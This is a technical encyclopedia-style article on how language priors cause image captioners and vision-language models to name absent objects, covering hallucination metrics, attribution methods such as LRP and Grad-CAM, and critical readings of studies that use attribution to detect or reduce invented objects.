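# Explanation-guided fine-tuning of image captioners against language priors

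## Language priors and invented objects in image captions

Explanation-guided fine-tuning of image captioners is a group of methods for keeping image captions true to the image. A captioner is a model that describes an image one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Captioners sometimes name objects that are absent from the image, typically ones that often accompany what is present, such as a fork beside a plate of food or a surfboard on a beach. The methods first compute an attribution map, which scores how much each image region and each earlier word contributed to one output word. They then use those scores to retrain the captioner or correct its output. Researchers tried the idea on small captioners around 2020 and have since applied it to large vision-language models (LVLMs), language models that receive an image as a sequence of tokens alongside text.

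### How a captioner chooses the next word

A captioner has an image encoder and a text decoder. The encoder turns the picture into numerical features, written *I* here. The decoder then gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next:

p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, I)

Here wₜ is the word at position t, and the model's inputs, the earlier words and the image, are to the right of the bar. A decoding rule picks a word from this distribution (the simplest rule takes the most probable one), appends it to the caption and repeats until the model produces an end marker. In training, the earlier words come from a human-written caption, and the standard loss is the sum of −log p over the correct words. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so if the earlier words alone make the correct word nearly certain, the model can reach a low loss on it without using the image.

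From about 2015 to 2021 the usual decoder was a recurrent network, most often a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads words in order and carries a running summary of them. Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Explain and Improve*, describe the common design. At each step the LSTM takes in the previous word and an average of the image features, Ī, and updates its summary, the hidden state hₜ. An attention module uses hₜ to weight the regions of the image and blends them into a context vector cₜ. A last layer turns the two vectors into probabilities pₜ. Leaving out the LSTM's internal memory, the steps are:

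hₜ = LSTM(wₜ₋₁, Ī, hₜ₋₁)

cₜ = ATT(hₜ, I)

pₜ = Predictor(hₜ, cₜ)

Treating hₜ as the text channel and cₜ as the image channel is only roughly right, because averaged image features also enter hₜ, and one of the two attention designs that Sun and colleagues studied mixes a text summary into cₜ.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes an LVLM as a vision encoder, a large language model and an alignment network that connects them. Developers train the vision encoder and the language model separately, align them on pairs of images and captions, then fine-tune all or part of the model on instructions about images. Image tokens, the user's instruction and the words written so far enter one sequence, so there is no separate vector like cₜ to inspect. The next-word probability keeps the same form, with the instruction as one more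 input.

For invented objects, the more important difference is what the decoder has learned before it receives any picture. A recurrent captioner usually learned its language from captions, which covered about 110,000 images in one of Sun and colleagues' set-ups. An LVLM's decoder has already learned from an enormous amount of general text. LVLMs also write much longer captions, and each additional noun may name an object that isn't in the picture. Captions with invented objects averaged nine words in a 2018 study of recurrent models, whereas *FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 101 words for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open LVLM from 2023 on which much of the research still relies.

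### How "man" beats "woman"

The language prior is the probability a model assigns to the next word based on text patterns alone. In the notation above it is p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), with *I* left out. Suppose a captioner has written "A snowy slope with a" and the caption will continue with "… snowboarding". The probabilities below are invented, but they show how the prior can determine the next word.

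| Input besides the earlier words | "man" | "woman" | "person" | other words | odds, "man" to "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no image | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 6 to 1 |
| photograph of a man snowboarding | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 40 to 1 |
| photograph with the snowboarder covered up | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 6 to 1 |
| photograph of a woman snowboarding | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.5 to 1 |

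The photograph of the woman shifts the odds fourfold towards "woman", but the text alone made "man" six times as likely, so "man" is still more probable. A decoder that always takes the most probable word would write "man" in all four cases. The caption would be right, or at least not visibly wrong, in two of them, which is partly why such errors are easy to miss.

In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found that a recurrent captioner they had fine-tuned on photographs of men and women used a word for the wrong gender on 34.1% of the images of women and 4.2% of the images of men. The overall error rate, 12.8%, hid this gap because the data had about three images of men for each image of a woman. When they covered the person with a flat patch of colour, the captioner still produced more than three captions about a man for every one about a woman. This result does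 not isolate the language prior, because the snowboard and the snow stayed visible, and a captioner can learn to associate "man" with the look of a snowboard as well as with the words around it. Burns and colleagues also noticed that annotators often wrote "man" for a snowboarder whose gender the picture did not reveal, so the training captions add to the problem.

The language prior is also useful. A caption needs grammar, and the image offers little help in choosing between "a" and "the". Likely relations between objects help too, since a small grey object beside a computer is probably a mouse, and some captioning research has deliberately supplied models with such regularities. The prior causes errors when a regularity that holds for most captions doesn't hold for the image. For example, it can lead a captioner to call a green banana "yellow". Because the same association can produce both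 correct and incorrect words, a method that simply weakened the prior everywhere would lose correct words along with the errors.

### Two sources of object hallucination

Object hallucination means naming an object that is not in the image. It can happen because the language prior overrides the image or because the model misreads the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to tell these causes apart. The researchers trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the earlier words alone, then checked which would have made the captioner's mistake. In one example, a captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a photograph that contained no fork. The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model ranked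 "fork" first.

Across five versions of one recurrent captioner, the more objects a version invented, the closer its errors were to the text-only model's rather than the image-only model's. Invented objects also tended to come late in the sentence, at the sixth word of nine on average, where a language prior has more preceding text to draw on. "Dining table" was the most common invention for nearly every model, often after "sitting" or "on top of". These results are good evidence that priors mattered in captioners of that generation, although the evidence is correlational and comes from a handful of related models.

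Sun and colleagues give the clearest case of a misread image. They examined six invented words using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes an output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. In five of the pictures, the image scores were mostly negative, meaning that the pixels counted against the word and the captioner had relied on the text. In the sixth, a man held a yellow frisbee and the caption called it a banana. The frisbee's pixels had positive scores, so the captioner did use the image for "banana" but misidentified the frisbee.

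Whether language priors are the main cause of LVLMs' errors is less settled than much of the recent literature suggests. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *NoLan* that they are. When shown six dwarfs in front of Snow White, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered that there were seven, and it gave the same answer without an image. *NoLan* also compares the model's output probabilities with and without the image on yes-or-no questions about objects. The two distributions were closer when the answer was wrong (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.46) than when it was right (1.20). When tested separately on the questions that the full model got wrong, LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder was right on 83% of them.

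The 83% is weaker support than it looks. Ren and colleagues also report a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%. If "the object is there" counts as the positive answer, as is usual, those figures imply that about four in five of the failures were real objects that LLaVA-1.5 had denied. On the remaining questions, where the model had affirmed an absent object, the encoder test was correct only about 15% of the time. So the experiment shows that the language side can lose something the encoder caught, but for invented objects it points, if anything, towards misreading of the image.

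Guo and colleagues analysed the modules of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 50 questions of the same kind. The attention modules, which bring in information from the image tokens, pushed towards the correct answer on average, even when the final answer was wrong. When it was wrong, the feed-forward modules in layers 16 to 22, which transform each token's representation separately, pushed away from the correct answer. Guo and colleagues attribute the language prior to these feed-forward modules. But only ten of the 50 answers were wrong, and a push away from the correct answer does not by itself show that text patterns caused it.

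*Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account, also using LLaVA-1.5-7B and yes-or-no questions. When asked whether a photograph of a toilet showed a sink, the model wrongly answered yes. Si and colleagues trace the error to the model using parts of the toilet as evidence for a sink. Toilets and sinks appear together so often in training data that the visual features of one have become tied to the word for the other. On this view the bias is still statistical, but it lies in the link between image and word, so comparing the model with and without the image would not expose it.

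Frequency counts cannot distinguish between these accounts. Li and colleagues found that about half of the objects that four early LVLMs invented in captions were among the ten most common in MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with object labels and human captions, but either mechanism would produce that pattern. Changing the image separates them better. If "fork" stays just as probable without the picture, the prior was enough to produce it. If covering the frisbee makes "banana" much less probable, the image led the model to produce it.

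### Counting invented objects

The usual measure for captions is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It matches the nouns in a caption, with a list of synonyms, against 80 types of object that annotators marked or mentioned for the image. Its two variants, and the coverage score that often accompanies them, are:

- CHAIR-S = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions
- CHAIR-I = invented objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned
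- coverage (or recall) = real objects mentioned ÷ real objects in the image

Suppose a picture shows a person, a dog, a frisbee and a bench, and the caption is "A man throws a frisbee to a dog beside a car". One of the four objects mentioned, the car, is invented, so CHAIR-I is 25%, and the caption counts as a failure for CHAIR-S. The caption mentions three of the four real objects, so coverage is 75%. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) includes coverage to check that a model has not reduced the number of invented objects by leaving out real content.

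The recurrent captioners of 2018 scored between 7.4% and 17.7% on CHAIR-S on the standard test images. Guo and colleagues report a CHAIR-S of 49.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a CHAIR-I of 14.8% and coverage of 80.6%. CHAIR-S is higher partly because the captions are longer. LVLM tests typically ask for a detailed description, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) allows up to 512 tokens for it.

Li and colleagues devised POPE, which tests a model with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of asking for a caption. Half the questions are about objects that are present and half about absent ones. POPE reports accuracy (correct answers ÷ all answers) and F1 (2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)). The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture. The last method,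 called adversarial sampling, tests learned associations most directly. Researchers still use POPE, for instance in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), but it measures question answering, so a gain on it may not carry over to captions.

Sun and colleagues used a narrower score, precision on frequent object words. A word's precision is the number of captions that use it correctly divided by the number that use it. They report a mean average precision (mAP) over the 20 most common object words in Flickr30K, a smaller caption dataset, and the 25 most common in MSCOCO. They left out recall, reasoning that a caption need not list everything in view. As a result, their score cannot show whether a captioner has merely started naming fewer objects.

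CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches human reference captions. As *CIDEr* (2014) defines it, each caption becomes a list of its short word sequences (n-grams), with more weight on sequences that are rare across the dataset. For sequences of length n, the score of a caption c against m references s₁, …, sₘ is the average cosine similarity between these weighted lists, gₙ:

CIDErₙ = (1/m) Σⱼ gₙ(c)·gₙ(sⱼ) ÷ (‖gₙ(c)‖ ‖gₙ(sⱼ)‖)

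The final CIDEr score is a weighted sum over several n-gram lengths. The MSCOCO evaluation server uses a variant, CIDEr-D, which according to *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adds safeguards against gaming the score. Papers usually rescale the result, so values above 100 are common. Much of this research uses CIDEr as a proxy for fluency, though a caption with one invented object can still match its references well.

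These scores count errors but do not explain individual ones, which attribution might help to do. A word is grounded if it is true of the image and the model produced it because of the image evidence for it. If an attribution map shows that all the support for "fork" came from the words "plate of food" and none from the image, the word is suspect even before anyone checks the photograph. The whole field rests on the hypothesis that such maps can also help correct these errors, either by strengthening the features that support a correct word during retraining or by suppressing an unsupported word during generation. A method that looks only for missing support would still miss the "banana" error in the frisbee example, because that word had plenty of support from the image.

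## Computing what the image and the earlier words contribute to a word

To distinguish the invented fork from the frisbee that was called a banana, researchers need to measure how much each input contributed to the word. They do this by reading the model's attention weights, computing gradients, propagating relevance backwards with LRP, or removing the image and comparing predictions. Researchers usually apply gradients and LRP to the word's logit, the raw score that the last layer gives it. A softmax function then turns the logits of all the words into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

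### Attention weights

Of the two attention designs that Sun and colleagues studied, adaptive attention is the one that mixes a text summary into the context vector:

cₜ = (1 − βₜ) Σₖ αₜₖ Iₖ + βₜ sₜ

Here Iₖ is the feature vector of region k, αₜₖ is its weight, and sₜ is the text summary. The weights are positive and sum to one, and βₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the text summary goes into the mixture.

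The model already computes attention weights when it generates a caption, and captioning papers have long shown them as heatmaps. But the weights are never negative, so they cannot mark evidence against a word. The model also computes them before it predicts the word, so the heatmap is the same for "man" as for "woman". Even βₜ is a poor measure of reliance on text, because the hidden state hₜ also reaches the last layer without passing through the attention module.

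Transformers make the maps harder to read. Early captioners had a single layer of attention over the image, whereas transformer captioners have several attention heads in every layer, as *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models* points out. A technique called attention rollout combines the layers by multiplying their attention matrices, starting from the identity matrix:

Ã⁽ˡ⁾ = A⁽ˡ⁾ · Ã⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

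The product still leaves out the features that the weights multiply. It also leaves out the feed-forward modules, to which Guo and colleagues attributed the language prior of LLaVA-1.5-7B. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested rollout on BERT, an older text-only transformer, after fine-tuning it to classify film reviews. Rollout's scores barely correlated with the effect of deleting each word (0.08 on one set of reviews, 0.04 on another).

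### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The gradient of a logit with respect to an input is the rate at which the logit would change if the input changed slightly. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the image features. In the form that Sun and colleagues applied to captioners, with z as the logit of the word and d running over the dimensions of a feature vector, the steps are:

gₖ = ∂z/∂Iₖ

w = Σₖ gₖ

CAMₖ = ReLU(Σ_d w_d Iₖ_d)

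The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. This leaves a map with one score per region, which Grad-CAM enlarges to the size of the picture. With the convolutional encoder that Sun and colleagues used, the map has only 14 × 14 cells before enlargement. Guided Grad-CAM adds pixel-level detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation, a gradient calculation that discards negative values at each ReLU layer. To score an earlier word, Sun and colleagues summed the gradients over its embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the model.

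Grad-CAM needs one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass (which computes the gradients) for each word explained. Because of its final ReLU, it cannot show image evidence against a word. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. If a logit has levelled off because the evidence for it is overwhelming, the gradient may be close to zero even though removing that evidence would change the caption. Integrated gradients, one of the methods that *Explaining transformer-based image captioning models* applies, reduces this problem by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as a blank image, to the real one, but it needs a backward pass for every step.

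### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the logit of one word and divides it among the inputs of the last layer. It then divides each of those shares among the inputs of the layer before, and continues until it reaches the pixels and the earlier words. Suppose a layer computes zⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ from inputs yᵢ, weights wᵢⱼ and a constant bⱼ, called the bias. If output j has relevance Rⱼ, the epsilon rule gives input i the share

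Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · yᵢwᵢⱼ ÷ (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

The small positive number ε keeps the denominator away from zero. The total relevance of input i is the sum of its shares from all outputs, Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ. LRP aims to conserve relevance, so that the scores in every layer add up to the logit:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = z

In practice, ε and the biases absorb some of it.

A captioner might give "fork" a logit of 4. In the last layer, one image feature adds 1, another subtracts 2, and the earlier words, "A plate of food and a", add 5. With no bias and a negligible ε, the epsilon rule assigns these amounts as relevance. The image's total relevance is −1, so it opposes the word overall, even though one of its features supports it, and the positive score comes from the text. In this one-layer case, relevance also equals the effect of removal, since the logit would be 5 without the image. As You and colleagues note,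 this equivalence holds for purely linear networks but not for those with nonlinear steps.

The alpha rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · [(1 + α) · (yᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ ÷ zⱼ⁺ − α · (yᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ ÷ zⱼ⁻]

The superscripts + and − denote the positive and negative parts, so in the example zⱼ⁺ is 6 and zⱼ⁻ is −2. The parameter α ≥ 0 sets how much the negative parts count.

| Input | Contribution to the logit | Epsilon rule | Alpha rule, α = 0 | Alpha rule, α = 1 |
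|---|---|---|---|---|
| image feature 1 | +1 | +1 | +0.67 | +1.33 |
| image feature 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| earlier words | +5 | +5 | +3.33 | +6.67 |
| image in total | −1 | −1 | +0.67 | −2.67 |
| all inputs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three versions conserve relevance, yet with α = 0 the image appears to support "fork". The sign of a score therefore depends on the rule as well as the model. Sun and colleagues used α = 0 only in the convolutional layers of the image encoder, and used the epsilon rule, with ε = 0.01, in the decoder. With this combination, evidence against a word that arises in the decoder still shows in the pixel scores, because a negative score that enters the encoder stays negative down to the pixels.

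A positive score means that an input raised the word's logit, but the word can still be wrong. For example, the yellow frisbee had positive relevance for "banana". LRP also does not explain why one word was more probable than another. If an image feature adds 1 to the logit of every word, it receives positive relevance for each of them but changes no probability. Explaining why "man" was more probable than "woman" would require propagating the difference between their logits.

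LRP takes about as much computation as a gradient, one forward and one backward pass per word, but someone has to choose a suitable rule for every type of layer.

### Carrying relevance through an attention captioner

The difficult layer in a recurrent captioner is the attention module, where image features and the hidden state interact. Sun and colleagues treated the attention weights as constants. Their adaptive-attention captioner has two LSTMs, a lower one that reads the words and an upper one that helps predict the next word. To explain a word, they went through the model in reverse:

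1. Divide the word's logit between the context vector and the hidden state of the upper LSTM.
2. Pass the upper LSTM's relevance back to the context vector, the lower LSTM and the upper LSTM's own previous state.
3. Divide the context vector's relevance among the image regions and the text summary, in proportion to the amount each added after weighting. Send nothing into the calculation that produced the weights.
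4. Pass the lower LSTM's relevance back to the previous word, the averaged image features and the earlier hidden states.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier position in the sentence. Then add up the image relevance from all positions and send it through the encoder to the pixels.

An earlier word's score is the sum of the relevance values across its embedding. The result is a signed score for every pixel and every earlier word, all on the same scale.

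The justification for step 3 is that attention mostly weights features. However, the step assigns the text no relevance for directing attention. If the words "a man riding a" lead the model to attend to the snow, and the snow features then raise the logit of "snowboard", the snow receives the relevance that passes through the context vector, even though the words directed attention to it. In such cases the method will overstate the image's contribution.

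### AttnLRP for transformers

Every layer of a transformer uses attention. Each token has a query, a key and a value vector. The model compares queries (Q) with keys (K) to compute the attention weights, A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where d is the dimension of a key vector. It then uses these weights to mix the values (V) into the output, O = AV. CP-LRP, an early adaptation of LRP to transformers, again held A constant. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) adds that early implementations did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks, which would be a serious gap if the language prior is stored in those blocks.

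Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules that carry relevance through the whole network, including the attention weights:

| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| linear layer | epsilon rule |
| activation function or normalisation | the relevance of each output passes unchanged to the matching input |
| matrix product, O = AV | R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) ÷ (2Oⱼₚ + ε), with the other half going to V in the same way |
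| softmax, s = softmax(x) | R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ)) |

The softmax rule does not pass on all the relevance it receives. A softmax over N inputs that are all zero still outputs 1/N for each. Achtibat and colleagues treat this default as a hidden bias that absorbs part of the relevance, so the scores of the input tokens may not add up exactly to the logit.

To test the rules, Achtibat and colleagues replaced input tokens in order of relevance and recorded how the model's confidence changed. Their score is the area between the curve for replacing the least relevant tokens first and the curve for replacing the most relevant first, so higher is better. The results here come from a text-only language model and an image classifier, not a captioner. On next-word prediction with LLaMA 2-7B, a language model from 2023, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, an adaptation of Grad-CAM 2.01 and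 the gradient multiplied by the input 0.18. On the image classifier, when both methods used a noise-reducing rule for linear layers, AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP was much smaller, 6.19 to 6.06. CP-LRP with the plain epsilon rule scored 2.53, so the choice of linear rule mattered far more in that model than the treatment of attention.

You et al. compared each method's scores with the effect on BERT of deleting each word, and found that CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights constant, agreed better. Its correlation was 0.52 on one set of film reviews, against 0.22 for AttnLRP, but the two were almost equal on the other set (0.26 and 0.25). They also showed that AttnLRP's scores depend on how a programmer groups a calculation. For example, 2 × 3 × 4 is 24 however it is grouped, but the rule that splits relevance equally between two factors gives the numbers 6, 6 and 12 if the first two are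 multiplied first, and 12, 6 and 6 if the last two are. Neither comparison included an LVLM, so which version of LRP suits one best remains an open question.

AttnLRP has nevertheless become a tool for LVLMs. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, add up the relevance of all image tokens, Φ_image, and of all text tokens, Φ_text, and define the image's share as

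Φ_image ÷ (Φ_image + Φ_text)

On 100 POPE questions about objects that were present, the image's share for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.10, but the share may differ in captions. Allouche and Keshet also rescaled the relevance scores to lie between 0 and 1, so an image that opposed the answer would not have a negative share (for the "fork" example, the unscaled ratio is −0.25). They propagated relevance only through the language model, back to the image tokens but not to the pixels.

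### Taking the image away

The most direct way to find out what an input contributed is to remove it and run the model again. For a model output f and a feature i, the leave-one-out score is

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

This takes an extra forward pass for every feature. A map of 500 image regions needs 500 extra passes per word, while AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues' count, needs two forward passes and one backward pass however many tokens there are. If the question is only how much the image as a whole contributed, one extra pass per word is enough. The contribution to a particular word w is then a difference of log-probabilities:

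Δ(w) = log p(w | earlier words, I) − log p(w | earlier words)

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, measure the change in the whole distribution instead. Their visual dependency is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions with and without the image:

Sₜ = Σ_w p(w | earlier words, I) · log [p(w | earlier words, I) ÷ p(w | earlier words)]

This is the average of Δ(w) over the vocabulary, weighted by each word's probability given the image. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the image changes none of these probabilities.

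A KL divergence describes the whole distribution over words at a position in the caption, not the particular word the model writes there. In the invented snowboarding example, with "other words" treated as a single entry, visual dependency is 0.27 for the photograph of the man and 0.35 for the photograph of the woman. Yet the captioner still writes "man" for the woman, even though the image slightly lowers that word's probability, from 0.48 to 0.45. Δ("man") is therefore −0.06 at a position where visual dependency is high. A method that rewarded every high-dependency token would reward this mistake.

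Ye and colleagues examined visual dependency in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open LVLM, mostly on maths problems with diagrams. Visual dependency was high for only a small minority of tokens. Numbers, geometric terms, verbs and adjectives scored higher than less informative words, as did tokens that GPT-5 had marked as impossible to infer without the picture. These patterns suggest that the measure picks out visual content on average, at least in reasoning tasks.

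Ye and colleagues overstate the measure when they describe it as isolating the causal effect of the image. A model that normally receives a picture may behave oddly without one, so the divergence may reflect both the lost evidence and a reaction to unusual input. Blanking or blurring the picture instead of deleting it can give different values. The formula also holds the earlier words fixed, although the model wrote them with access to the image. Once a caption reads "A man on a snowy slope is riding a", the word "snowboard" stays likely without the photograph, so its visual dependency is low even if the image influenced the whole sentence. LRP has a similar limitation, because it does not trace the relevance assigned to an earlier word back to the image evidence that led the model to write that word.

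Removing features one at a time can also misjudge their importance. If two regions each contain enough evidence for "dog", removing either one alone changes little, so both look unimportant. When features are multiplied together, the method instead overstates their total contribution. In the 2 × 3 × 4 example, setting any one number to zero reduces the product from 24 to 0, so the three leave-one-out scores add up to 72.

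### Testing the maps on captioners

Sun and colleagues used removal to check the maps from the other methods, on recurrent captioners trained on MSCOCO. For the image test, they divided each picture into 8 × 8 patches, added up the relevance in each patch, and covered the 20 most relevant patches with the average colour of the training data. They then had the captioner describe the masked picture and counted how often the object word disappeared. They ran this test on 9,645 object words, using only the adaptive-attention captioner. Masking based on the pixel-level maps from LRP, Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation removed the word more often than masking based on attention heatmaps, though Sun and colleagues don't name a single best method among the three.

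The result indicates that the pixel-level maps found regions the captioner needed. The test is coarse, though, because the captioner wrote a new sentence each time. A word can disappear because the rest of the sentence changed, even if the model could still recognise the object.

The text test was better controlled. Sun and colleagues deleted the three earlier words that each method ranked most relevant, kept the image unchanged, and measured the target word's new probability. They tested only target words after the sixth position, so that each had enough text before it. Across roughly 3,500 object words and 11,500 function words in each of two captioners, deleting the words chosen by LRP lowered the target's probability most often and by the largest average amount. The gradient methods also beat random deletion. Attention over image regions doesn't rank earlier words, so it couldn't be tested.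 Random deletion is a weak baseline, since deleting the words just before the target probably hurts the prediction more than deleting words from anywhere in the sentence.

Both tests rank pixels against pixels or words against words, so neither checks whether LRP divides relevance correctly between the image and the text. Deciding whether a word came from the language prior depends on that division, and treating attention weights as constants directly affects it.

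For the localisation test, Sun and colleagues took about 4,700 correctly predicted object words per captioner and measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box that annotators had drawn around the object:

correctness = positive relevance inside the box ÷ positive relevance in the whole image

The three pixel-level methods located objects as well as attention or better, except in the captioner with multi-head attention, where at least one head located the object accurately. That captioner's attention score had an advantage because it came from the best of eight heads, chosen with the box already known. The test also gave some support to treating the sign of LRP scores as meaningful, since little of the negative relevance fell inside the box. A large share of Guided Grad-CAM's negative scores did fall inside it, so a negative score from that method does not mean that a pixel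 opposes the word.

A high correctness score shows that a map matches the object's position, but not that the model used those pixels. A map that only traced the most prominent shape in the picture could score well, and guided backpropagation and LRP both fail some sanity checks designed to detect such maps. A map can also score low without being wrong, because the sea around a surfboard is real evidence for "surfboard". The test covered only correct words, so it cannot show how the maps behave when the captioner names an object that is not in the picture.

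## Whether attribution separates invented words from grounded ones

Methods that use attribution to counter invented objects assume that the image supports invented words less than grounded ones. The invented fork fits this assumption, but the frisbee captioned as a banana does not. Individual examples cannot show how common each kind of error is. A better test is to score many correct and invented words and measure how much the two sets of scores overlap.

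### A detection test on a recurrent captioner

Sun and colleagues ran such a test on their adaptive-attention captioner, using the Flickr30K test images because that dataset's vocabulary is less balanced than MSCOCO's. The test covered the 20 most common object words, which the captioner had used correctly 1,027 times and wrongly 715 times. For each use, they computed an image map and reduced it to a single number, either its maximum, mean, median or 5% quantile (the value that the lowest 5% of the scores fall below). As a baseline, they used 1 − βₜ, the weight the captioner's gate gives to the image rather than the text summary.

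They compared these numbers by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If s is the score, and one correct and one invented word are drawn at random,

AUC = P(s(correct word) > s(invented word))

with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank the invented word higher.

| Number taken from the map | LRP | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | Attention |
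|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 0.602 | 0.594 | 0.439 | 0.462 | 0.560 |
| median | 0.582 | 0.573 | 0.536 | 0.517 | 0.514 |
| mean | 0.580 | 0.586 | 0.432 | 0.465 | 0.531 |
| maximum | 0.517 | 0.558 | 0.574 | 0.558 | 0.517 |

The best result, 0.602 for LRP, means that a randomly chosen correct word scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one about 60% of the time. Sun and colleagues say that LRP recognises invented words only "weakly". If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch half of the invented words would also flag about 36% of the correct ones. About 49% of the flagged words would be invented, compared with 41% of all the words in the test, so a flag would be weak evidence that any particular word is invented.

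LRP shows which pixels mattered, but it was no better at detecting invented words than the gate, which the captioner computes anyway and which scored an AUC of 0.6005. The difference between them is negligible, because the standard error of an AUC near 0.6 is about 0.014 with this many words. The LRP figure is also slightly inflated because it is the best of four statistics on the same words.

The maximum of the LRP map hardly separated invented words from correct ones (0.517), so the most supportive pixels were about as strong for both. The 5% quantile did better, but Grad-CAM was almost as good on the same statistic. Because Grad-CAM cannot show evidence against a word, the LRP result is only weak support for the idea that invented words stand out by the evidence against them rather than by a lack of evidence for them.

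The choice of words may explain part of the overlap. Half of the 20 words refer to people, including "man", "woman", "boy", "child" and "men", so many of the errors were probably wrong words for a person who was in the picture. Such errors can have strong image support. The captioner's confidence may also have influenced the scores, because LRP scores add up roughly to the word's logit and low relevance can therefore reflect low confidence. Sun and colleagues did not compare the maps with the word's probability, an obvious alternative that takes little compute.

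### Relevance and wrong answers in an LVLM

Allouche and Keshet looked for a similar link in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using yes-or-no questions instead of captions. Their method, LIME, adjusts the model's keys and values while it answers to move relevance from text tokens to image tokens. They report that image relevance tends to be lowest and most diffuse when the model is wrong. However, their breakdown by outcome gives only the changes that LIME caused, so it does not show how much right and wrong answers differed beforehand. The breakdown covers the same 100 POPE questions on which the image's average share of relevance was 0.10.

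| Answer without LIME → with LIME | Questions | Change in the image's share of relevance | Change in the part of image relevance inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong → right | 23 | +0.121 | +0.147 |
| right → right | 64 | +0.058 | +0.071 |
| wrong → wrong | 11 | +0.031 | +0.026 |
| right → wrong | 2 | +0.019 | −0.008 |

The image's share rose about four times as much in the answers that LIME corrected as in those that stayed wrong. But all 100 questions were about objects that were present, so every wrong answer was a false "no" and the sample contains no invented objects. Allouche and Keshet computed relevance for whichever answer the model gave, so the change for a corrected answer compares a map for "no" with a map for "yes", while for an unchanged answer both maps are for "no". If "yes" generally draws more on the visible object than "no", the corrected answers would show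 a larger shift for that reason alone.

The deliberate interventions are more informative. Allouche and Keshet kept the optimisation procedure the same and varied which tokens it favoured and in which direction:

| Change to relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 83.24% |
| raise a random set of tokens | 83.35% |
| raise all image tokens | 90.44% |
| raise image tokens in the object's region | 92.12% |
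| lower all image tokens | 82.65% |
| lower image tokens in the object's region | 79.82% |

The random version had almost no effect, so disturbing the model in this way does not help by itself. Location also mattered, since lowering relevance only in the object's region reduced the score by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 when relevance was lowered across the whole image. This suggests that the image's total share of relevance is a poor guide to an answer, because the answer depends on support from the right part of the picture.

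Like the breakdown by outcome, the experiment is one-sided. According to Allouche and Keshet, it used only questions whose right answer was "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would score 100%. Some of the gain could therefore come from the model answering "yes" more often. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because LIME also improved accuracy on balanced POPE questions, but Allouche and Keshet report no reversed versions there. The reported scores are also inconsistent with the description. With only "yes" questions, an accuracy of 83.24% implies an F1 of 90.9%, but they report an F1 of 83.12%, so either the questions or the score must differ from what they describe.

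Even taken at face value, the interventions show only that edits that raise image relevance can change answers. The detection test addresses a different question, whether low relevance in an ordinary run identifies a mistake.

### Attention to the image during errors

Attention gives some support to the premise in captions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied captions of MSCOCO images, mainly from LLaVA-1.5-7B. They found that each new token's total attention to the image tokens declined as the text went on. Invented objects clustered late in the text and were markedly more common among tokens in the lowest 30% of image attention values than elsewhere.

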